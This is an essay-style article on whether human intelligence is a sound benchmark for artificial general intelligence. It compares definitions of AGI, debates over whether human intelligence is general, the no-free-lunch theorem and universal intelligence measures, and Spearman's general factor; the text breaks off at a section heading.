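# Whether human general intelligence is a valid benchmark for artificial general intelligence

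## How AGI came to be defined by comparison with people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs well across a wide range of mental tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess engine or a spelling checker, which does only one job. When researchers began to use the term, the human mind was their only example of such breadth, and most of them defined AGI by comparison with people.

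Definitions of AGI differ widely in which people they use for comparison. They include a well-educated adult, the median practitioner of each skill, the paid workforce as a whole, and the greatest scientists and artists in history. A system could match an educated adult and still fall far short of Einstein. So whether human ability is a sound benchmark for AGI depends on whose ability is used and what the comparison is for.

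### Definitions built on jobs

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Gubrud (1997). *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud's AGI had to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and be usable almost anywhere in industry or the armed forces "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". The last condition is the most important. The machine had to be able to replace human brains in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but it did not have to be conscious or designed like a brain. This compares the machine with whoever currently does each job. Since nobody does all of them, the standard is closer to a group of workers than to one person, despite the singular "brain".

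Gubrud also expected human equivalence to describe the eventual machines poorly. Even a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would never tire, and its owners could make copies that didn't need twenty years of schooling, so it would probably surpass people from the start.

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001. It became the title of a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. The book defines AGI as having some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones. This definition shows that a comparison with people is optional, but without one, "a variety of complex problems" sets no threshold for deciding when AGI exists. Legg reintroduced the comparison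 by describing AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary jobs machines could perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length. Nilsson's sample, from an American list of job classifications, includes dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor. He anticipated that colleagues might call the test too hard and answered, "After all, humans do all of those things", although no one person does them all.

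*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed this difficulty. It imagined a vocational exam for each important job and doubted that any one person could pass a long list of them. Unusually able people might pass nearly all of them if they had an entire lifetime to train for each skill. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the test from what a system can do today to what it could learn to do. Nilsson had also loosened the test. His first wording required programs to perform the jobs, while a later passage required only the capability to automate them, since many of today's jobs will disappear.

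The best-known definition based on work comes from OpenAI, whose 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires systems to beat people, whereas Nilsson required only acceptable work. It does not mention learning or specify which humans the systems must outperform. The natural reading is people who do the work for a living, since a firm choosing between a machine and an accountant would compare the machine with accountants rather than with the average adult. OpenAI has not used this definition consistently. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans", without reference to work, and Altman (2026) uses the term in *Our principles* without defining it.

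*AGI*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a stricter version of the Charter's test. It requires AI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months.

### Percentiles, educated adults and geniuses

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and objected that those like Legg's leave open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Their scheme, from Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold with a grid. One axis is generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and the other is performance, measured in percentiles of human ability.

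| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Human-in-the-loop computing, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
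| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen | None |
| 4: Exceptional (first called "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues rate a system as general at a given performance level if it reaches that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They judge what a system could do, whether or not it has been deployed, because legal or social obstacles may delay deployment. They regard "Competent AGI" as the best match for most older definitions, but place the definition in OpenAI's Charter higher, at "Exceptional".

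Above the lowest levels, the percentiles refer only to "skilled adults", meaning adults who have the skill in question. For written English, these are people who are literate and fluent. If only two adults in a hundred could read music, a program that sight-reads better than half of those who can would be at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and the 99th percentile of all adults. The reference group also changes with every task. A Competent AGI has to equal the median programmer at programming, the median translator at translation, and so on through most of the list, which hardly any individual could do.

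*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different human standard, requiring a system to at least match a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The abilities it tests come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test scores. Ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, count for 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI (GPT-5 reached 57%). The adult is somewhat idealised. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a college degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short.

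Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets an even higher standard, one that no human being has ever met. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, quotes him as asking for "all the cognitive capabilities humans can—and I mean all", up to the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists.

Legg now splits the term in two, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI, which Legg expects some years later, covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The split makes room for both Hassabis's version and the older one, but a single company has still proposed several standards of comparison. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg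 and Morris, propose another, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

The definitions line up as follows.

| Definition | Whose performance counts | On which tasks | Do it already, or be able to learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Whoever would otherwise be needed | Almost any phase of industrial or military operations | Be usable in the work; also acquire general knowledge |
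| Nilsson, 2005 | People in ordinary jobs, taken together | Paid jobs, manual ones included | Do it acceptably; actual replacement of workers not required |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | "Humans", probably those who do the work | Most economically valuable work | Do it already, and better |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | For each task, adults with that skill | Most non-physical tasks | Both: learning new skills is one of the tasks |
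| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | One well-educated adult, idealised | Ten broad mental abilities | Do the tests already; storing new information is one ability |
| Hassabis, 2026 | All humans, the greatest included | All cognitive capabilities | Show every capability, learning among them |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Most people | Cognitive tasks people typically perform | Pass tests of them, with no weak point found in months of search |
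| Legg, full AGI | All humans, exceptional ones included | The entire range of human cognition | Show the full range, up to new theories |

### Human-level AI and economy-level AI

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish human-level AI from economy-level AI, a distinction that sorts many of the entries in this table. Their definition concerns human-level AI, which matches the range of abilities that one well-educated person often has. Economy-level AI would match the abilities of the whole workforce, including the specialised know-how of every trade. They deliberately exclude the pooled knowledge and skill of all educated people, which they call a "superhuman aggregate". An AI could therefore score 100% on their test without knowing how to file a customs declaration or read a mammogram, which most educated adults don't know either.

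Gubrud, Nilsson and the Charter define AGI at or near the economy level, while Legg's minimal AGI is at the human level. The definition from Morris and colleagues is harder to classify because it compares the machine with a different set of practitioners for each task, so a machine that passed on most tasks could do far more kinds of task than one person can.

The practical difference between human-level AI and economy-level AI depends on learning. An educated adult who is not a paralegal can become one. If an AI matched that adult in the capacity to learn as well as in present ability, its owners could make many copies and train each for a different occupation, and the copies together would approach economy-level AI. If it matched only the adult's present ability, its owners could not do this. Hendrycks and colleagues test for lasting memory, but it counts for only a tenth of the total score,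 and they warn that a system scoring 90% overall and zero on that part would have a kind of amnesia. An AI could therefore score highly while lacking the ability to learn that it would need to take on jobs across the economy.

### What the yardstick is for

Morris and colleagues note that people use the concept of AGI to state goals, make predictions and mark risks. For these purposes, people can use human intelligence as a target, a unit of measurement or a basis for predicting consequences, and each of these uses needs its own evidence. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a measurement, so the same measurement can be valid for one use and not for another. For example, a written driving exam is fairly good evidence that someone knows the rules of the road but much weaker evidence that they can park.

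When AGI is a target, its definition has to show when the target has been reached. A human standard suits this purpose fairly well, because people prove that the abilities are possible and because matching them would be meaningful; Burnell and colleagues speak of a philosophical milestone. A target also needs a clear account of which abilities count and a way for observers to agree that a system has them. The Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" can guide a company's mission without that precision, but it would be hard to apply in a contract. From 2019, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft tied Microsoft's commercial rights to the arrival of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how that arrangement changed. Press reports in 2024 described a private definition of AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in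 profit. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The clause apparently ended in April 2026, when new terms made payments independent of technological progress. The profit figure was easier to check than the Charter's phrase, but it did not measure intelligence, since, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone also earns billions.

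Using people as a unit of measurement, as in "this model is at the 90th percentile", requires a fixed reference group. Otherwise, the sight-reading program above could jump from the 50th percentile to the 99th without any change in the program. The test must also measure the same ability in a machine as in a person. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, stresses that designers built human tests to tell people apart or judge their fitness for a task, and assumed that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. The driving exam, for example, can leave much untested because a person who has learned the rules can almost certainly also recognise a pedestrian, which is not guaranteed for a machine. Once a system beats everyone, percentiles also cannot show by how much.

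Predicting consequences is the most demanding use of these tests, and their designers are cautious about it. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that their score directly predicts automation. Burnell and colleagues recommend forecasting economic effects with trials in real workflows, as a complement to cognitive tests. One reason for caution, according to Davis, is that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did in it, so its human-level abilities may be irrelevant to its usefulness.

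The label "human-level" can also give the wrong idea of what such a machine would be like. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, points out that the first machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would be much better than a person at many of them. Anyone who imagined it as an additional competent colleague would underestimate its effects. The largest effects could also come before AI reaches human level. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI as they define it, including a system able to engineer a pandemic pathogen and one able to do all of AI research unaided.

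## Arguments over whether the human mind is general

Definitions of AGI that use a human standard assume that people have general intelligence, which Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked for many years at Meta, disputes. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that Meta disliked the term AGI because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized". If he is right, a machine could match people at everything they do and still not be general, so calling it "human-level" and calling it "general" would require separate evidence.

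### The case against human generality

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, give the fullest version of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They discuss two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The second is that human intelligence can specialise in apparently any task, from medicine to plumbing, although different people specialise in different ones. Goldfeder and colleagues call both reasons circular because they define generality in human terms and then present humanity as the best example of it. If a test includes only tasks that people can do, people will do well across the whole test, but they would do badly on an added section on echolocation, which bats use to find their way in the dark.

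A circular argument can still have a true conclusion, so Goldfeder and colleagues also need evidence that human abilities are narrow. They point to evolution, which shaped people for survival in the physical world. Walking is easier than chess for people but harder for computers, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox. On this account, walking seems simple only because evolution equipped people so well for it.

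Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. Chess programs beat him easily and are no longer difficult to write, so the group concludes that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards and that people in general are bad at it. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun had explained on a podcast that choosing a good move means searching a branching tree of possible continuations, and that people lack the memory and speed to search much of it.

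The chess example shows that people are far from the best possible players, but it is weaker evidence about how broad human intelligence is. Humans did not evolve to play chess, yet most people can learn it. A general intelligence could be mediocre at everything it learned. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude this possibility by requiring adaptation "at a high level", so their conclusion depends on how high that level is. If people must always match the best specialised machine, they will fail at more tasks as machines improve, even if they remain just as versatile.

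Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had already tried to prove that people are not general, first in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) and then in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything another agent can learn, so a single task that some agent can learn and no human can would show that humans are not general. His candidates, taken from AI research of the time, include reconstructing a face from a recording of a voice, recovering a password from the sound of typing, and telling from an image of the retina whether someone smokes. Yampolskiy claims that people without computers cannot do such things to any degree. That is probably too strong, since most listeners can guess a speaker's sex and rough age, but the retina example is harder to dispute.

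He also quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's in which a surgeon cuts one of an infant's optic nerves and reconnects its roughly one million fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but with the pixels scrambled, and LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual system relies on local connections, which help because neighbouring points in a natural image are usually related. A computer network without that built-in assumption would learn equally well from either arrangement. The example is hypothetical, but it plausibly suggests that human learning depends on assumptions about the world and works badly where they are false.

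Yampolskiy counts a mind or machine as general only if it can learn everything that anything can learn. Neither humans nor bats qualify, since bats can do things that people can't and only people can learn chess. Yampolskiy accepts this and concludes that AGI is the same thing as superintelligence, and that the "takeoff" from one to the other will be sudden. But the sudden takeoff follows only because he has defined the two identically. A definition can't show how long it will take to get from a machine that matches an educated adult to one that surpasses everybody.

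### Hassabis's reply and Turing machines

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis publicly disputed LeCun's podcast remark that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder quotes his reply that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from, but argued that the human brain and large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called them approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that, suitably programmed, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. In response to the chess example, Hassabis said that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

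Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they are not confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses it, to mean adapting to any computable task given enough resources. They say people can do neither. They doubt that the brain is close to a Turing machine, and they think it would not matter if it were, because real people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

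They are right that this is the wrong test. Almost any programmable device with unlimited extra memory would pass it, including a 1980s home computer, which nobody would call intelligent. The test also covers only the ability to run a program, whereas learning means finding one. A person with pencil and paper could work through a chess program by hand, perhaps taking years over each move, without learning anything about chess. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran adds that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine, but usually much more slowly, which could make it much less intelligent.

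The point about a tiny sliver has a different weakness, because it applies equally to any brain or computer. There are 1,024 possible questions that consist of ten binary digits. If each has a yes-or-no answer, there are 2^1024 possible answer keys, a number with 309 digits. No brain or computer could learn more than a tiny fraction of these keys, and most of them are random lists with no pattern to find. People cannot learn every key, but this does not make them specialised in any way that distinguishes them from machines.

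Hassabis's example of the 747 is better evidence, because it concerns something people have really done. But thousands of engineers built the aircraft, with tools, textbooks and centuries of earlier science. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence always depends on such support. They define it as a disposition to perform tasks, and attribute it to an agent together with its context, which can include technology, language and other agents. Their analogy is a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb although none of its parts can do so alone. They conclude that intelligence is specific to particular tasks and that no single scale can rank different agents. This seems to go too far, since the same battery can power many circuits and the same person can work in many settings. Still, the 747 is better evidence for the generality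 of a whole society than for that of one mind.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Several people in this debate appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search algorithms, which try one candidate solution after another in the hope of finding a good one. Assume a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem f gives each candidate a score. An algorithm a tries m different candidates and obtains a list of scores d. The theorem is then:

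Σ P(d | f, m, a), summed over all possible problems f, is the same for every algorithm a.

Here P is the probability that the algorithm obtains that list of scores. Any measure of how well the search went depends on d, so all algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight.

For example, if three closed boxes each hold either a coin or nothing, there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever two boxes someone opens, they will find at least one coin in six of the eight. If the middle box holds a coin more often than the others, it is better to open that one first, but then the arrangements are no longer equally likely.

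The theorem applies equally to people, general AI and specialised AI, so it cannot show that people are less general than a machine could be. It also does not rule out a learner that does well on most problems that really occur. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, notes that a universe with particular laws of physics does not present every possible problem equally often. Yampolskiy also cites research in which Max Tegmark and colleagues attribute part of the success of neural networks to physics. Data from the natural world tend to have symmetries and simple local patterns. A learner that assumes such patterns can succeed at a huge range of real tasks, and it does worse mostly on tasks that hardly ever arise, such as seeing through a scrambled optic nerve.

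Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless use the theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a different argument, and it works only if learning one task does not help with others. Learning to read, for example, makes a person better at law, cookery and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and do harm when they compete, so only experiments can settle whether breadth reduces performance.

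Their main empirical example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry would match a protein specialist, unless it had specialised parts inside it. That exception is a large one. Some big models already send each input to a particular subset of their parameters, and a system can have specialised parts while being general as a whole. The human brain, which Goldfeder and colleagues call "a system of systems", may be an example. (Economists have other reasons for expecting specialisation, which would hold even among identical generalists.)

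Yampolskiy tries to get around the theorem by letting an AI choose among many algorithms. This doesn't work because a collection of algorithms plus a rule for choosing between them is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, have a better answer to the theorem, which is to give some problems more weight than others. They wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, robots and chatbots alike. IQ would not do, because it only ranks a person within a group. Their starting point was an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote this as:

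Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which takes actions and receives observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which total reward can't exceed 1. Each environment includes a goal, in the form of the rewards it gives.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
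- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a polynomial that fits all four numbers could give 58.

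On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. It earns a high reward in chess, but the measure gives little weight to environments as complex as chess, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards in which situations would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue's engineers would have to reprogram it. Human generality is then a matter of degree, and people can be much more general than a chess computer without being perfectly general.

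However, nobody can calculate a person's score, because no program can compute K in general. Any real test would need an approximation. K also depends somewhat on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter argue that K differs little between reasonable languages, but a difference of 20 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg's later definitions of minimal and full AGI returned to human abilities, which testers can at least sample.

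Goldfeder and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter as saying that human intelligence is "far too limited". In the introduction to *Universal Intelligence*, however, Legg and Hutter use those words to criticise the practice of calling a machine intelligent only when it resembles people. This gives less support to the claim that people are narrow specialists than a criticism of human intelligence would.

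### Chollet's middle position and its rival

Chollet agrees with LeCun that people are specialised in comparison with all conceivable tasks. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet gives multiplying ten-digit numbers and handling spaces of four or more dimensions as examples of human limits. He also describes an experiment with the travelling salesman problem. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. The two tasks are almost the same, but people evolved to find only short routes, because that is the useful skill.

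Unlike LeCun, Chollet keeps the word "general". He uses it for the ability to handle entirely new tasks anywhere within human experience, and acknowledges that this is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, but it seems to be normal English to call something "general" within a limited scope, as with a general hospital that treats only people.

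Chollet measures intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". His measure considers the skill a system ends up with, its priors (what it knew or assumed at the start), its experience, and how much new situations differ from those it has met. A system earns more credit for reaching a given skill with less built-in knowledge and less practice. Otherwise, developers could get a high score just by using enough training data. Chollet's ARC puzzles, most recently ARC-AGI-3, apply this idea. He thinks researchers should measure AI progress against people, because human tasks are the only range they currently know how to test.

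Goldfeder and colleagues accept the emphasis on learning but reject humans as the reference point. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. In their view, a good goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and existing definitions of AGI fail to meet at least one of these criteria. They consider the "well-educated adult" benchmark used by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent, because an adult isn't general. They consider universal intelligence unachievable with finite resources, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter unmeasurable, because the list of valuable tasks keeps growing.

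SAI has some of the same problems. Half of its definition still uses human performance as the threshold. To measure the speed of learning, someone must also choose the tasks, the starting knowledge and the level of skill that counts as having learned, which brings back the problem of the growing list of tasks. The other half depends on "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. They make a good case for testing how systems learn as well as what they can already do, but Chollet's definition already included that, and it handles prior knowledge better than a simple measure of speed does.

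### Whether AI already has human-level intelligence

Four academics drew almost the opposite conclusion from human limitations in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has general intelligence. Chen's summary, in an account by Johnson for the University of California San Diego, is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.)

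Chen and colleagues argue that AI should be held to the same standard of general intelligence as individual people. People who deny that current AI is general often ask it to be perfectly reliable, master every field or make revolutionary discoveries. We call individuals generally intelligent even though none can do every cognitive task and few make revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues therefore require solid performance across a range of fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They arrange the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where judges in one 2025 study took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the top is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In early 2026 they placed the best models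 in the lower two tiers, which they considered more than enough to count as general intelligence.

According to a passage that Easwaran quotes under the Daily Nous post, they assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does as too remote from most discussion of AI. Making this assumption without trying to refute LeCun is reasonable if the question is whether machines have whatever people have. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they then slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because some definitions of AGI require far more than one person's abilities.

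Other philosophers on Daily Nous attacked the inference from performance to intelligence. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a gigantic table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. We trust the same answers from a person because we know that a human brain produced them. Legg and Hutter had considered this objection in 2007 and said that they did not care how a system worked, as long as it succeeded in a wide range of environments. Their approach is better for predicting what a machine will do, but it requires tests that cover that range. Maudlin's point therefore supports Davis's warning that tests designed for people can leave too much untested in a machine.

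The appeal to fairness also has a limit, because it excuses a machine for lacking abilities that ordinary individuals lack, such as expertise in every field, but not for lacking abilities that nearly all healthy adults have. Chen and colleagues say that learning slowly does not disqualify a machine, since a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of skill at chess, but individuals are general despite knowing so little in large part because they can learn new skills. Chollet would count the slower learner as less intelligent, as would Goldfeder and colleagues.

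### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of this dispute comes from different requirements for the word "general".

| Position | What "general" requires | Do people qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfeder and colleagues | High-level ability beyond the tasks evolution favoured | No |
| Yampolskiy | Ability to learn anything any other agent can learn | No |
| Hassabis | An architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough resources | Yes |
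| Legg and Hutter | No threshold; a score across all computable environments | To some degree |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new tasks within human experience | Yes, within that range |
| Chen and colleagues | The broad competence of an individual person | Yes, by assumption |

Replacing the word "general" with its definition removes most of the conflict. LeCun and Hassabis agree that Carlsen plays chess imperfectly, that finite systems have to specialise somewhat, and that people have adapted to many tasks their ancestors never faced. Kahn reported in Fortune that at Davos in January 2026 both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it.

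That last judgement conflicts with the *Nature* comment, though again partly because the standards differ, since Hassabis wants a machine to match the greatest scientists and artists. Standards can also change over time. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. He thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. Researchers can study learning from experience without agreeing on a definition of AGI, by giving a model and a person the same unfamiliar job and comparing how much each improves over several months.

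## What correlations among human test scores show

Psychologists used the term "general intelligence" long before AI researchers did, and they meant something they could measure. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and a century of studies has confirmed it. The pattern would show that human intelligence is general, contrary to LeCun, only if a single general ability produces it and if differences between people reveal how each person's mind works.

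### Spearman's general factor

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's rankings in various subjects with their performance on simple tests of the senses. For one preparatory school, he had the pupils' rankings in four subjects and in music, and a measure of how well they could tell two nearly identical tones apart. The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

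| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Telling tones apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Telling tones apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Music correlates more strongly with classics than with telling tones apart, which looks much more like a musical skill.

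Spearman thought measurement error made the observed correlations lower than the true ones. At a village school, rankings of the children's intelligence had an average correlation of 0.38 with tests of hearing, sight and judging weights. The intelligence rankings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sense tests with one another at 0.25. Spearman corrected for error by dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gives about 1. He concluded that what the intelligence rankings had in common was also what the sense tests had in common.

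To check this correction, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the correction raised this to 1.00, the right answer, since both had aimed at the same bands. The experiment shows that the formula can detect a common target, but not that the figures from the village school were accurate enough to rely on. Spearman wrote that his law of the "Universal Unity of the Intellective Function" needed much more evidence. He also found exceptions. What two Latin exercises shared overlapped by only about 74% with what two French exercises shared, so each language also involved something specific to it.

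### How factor analysis works

Spearman's idea led to factor analysis, a family of methods that summarise many correlated scores by a few underlying dimensions. The simplest version has one dimension, g, the general factor:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + sᵢ

Here λᵢ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly scores on it depend on g, and sᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the tests share only g, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.63 would correlate at about 0.4.

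This implies that, for any four tests, the correlation of the first and third times that of the second and fourth should equal the correlation of the first and fourth times that of the second and third. For French, English, tones and music in Spearman's table, the products are 0.65 × 0.51 = 0.33 and 0.57 × 0.54 = 0.31. Some other sets of four fit less well.

Researchers often report how much of the variation in scores a single dimension can capture. One way to calculate it uses the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between people. Suppose that ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4 and that each has a variance of 1. Since the tests are interchangeable, the component weights them equally. Its eigenvalue, the amount of variance it captures, is the sum of any row of the correlation table, counting the test's correlation of 1 with itself:

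1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6

The ten tests have a total variance of 10, so the first component accounts for 46% of it and the other nine account for 6% each. A one-factor model of the same scores would attribute 40% to g, because the first component also includes a little of the variance specific to each test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same statistics to AI models, reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human tests.

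Even with these correlations, a person's abilities can be quite uneven. If two tests correlate at 0.4 and scores follow a bell curve, people at the 98th percentile on one test have an average score at only about the 79th percentile on the other, and nearly one in five of them score below average on it.

### Thurstone, Carroll and the hierarchy of abilities

In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone objected that a single factor lumps together abilities worth keeping apart. Many different sets of factors can reproduce the same correlations, just as a surveyor can map towns equally well using their distances north and east or their distances along two other directions. Thurstone preferred a set in which each test depended on as few factors as possible. This gave him no general factor and about seven "primary" abilities, including verbal comprehension, number and memory. However, the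 primary abilities correlated with one another, so analysing those correlations produced a general factor, as Thurstone later accepted.

John Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) reanalysed more than 460 data sets from this research. Carroll arranged the results in a hierarchy, with many narrow abilities at the base, a few broad ones such as reasoning and acquired knowledge above them, and g at the top. Psychologists combined this hierarchy with a similar scheme by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form CHC theory, the source of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

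Horn and Carroll, two founders of CHC theory, disagreed about g. Horn considered it a hodgepodge of distinct abilities whose content depended on the tests used. Carroll accepted g but acknowledged that its ingredients "flavored" it. The dispute doesn't affect how Hendrycks and colleagues score AI, because they add up scores for the ten broad abilities without using g.

If Horn was right, different collections of tests should produce different versions of g. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their relatives and spouses. They took 42 tests from three batteries developed by different psychologists. The g factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five batteries with 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations were at least 0.95, except for those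 involving a battery of only four similar puzzles, where the lowest was 0.77. Carroll's remark about flavour therefore seems to apply mainly to narrow batteries.

These results make it hard to dismiss g as an accident of test design, but they don't show that g is a single thing. Two large, well-run opinion polls will also agree closely, although each summarises thousands of separate opinions. Johnson and colleagues stress that g accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. They also stress that the rest isn't just noise, since different test batteries detected some of the same remaining differences, for example in memory span and skill with numbers.

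### Whether abler people are more specialised

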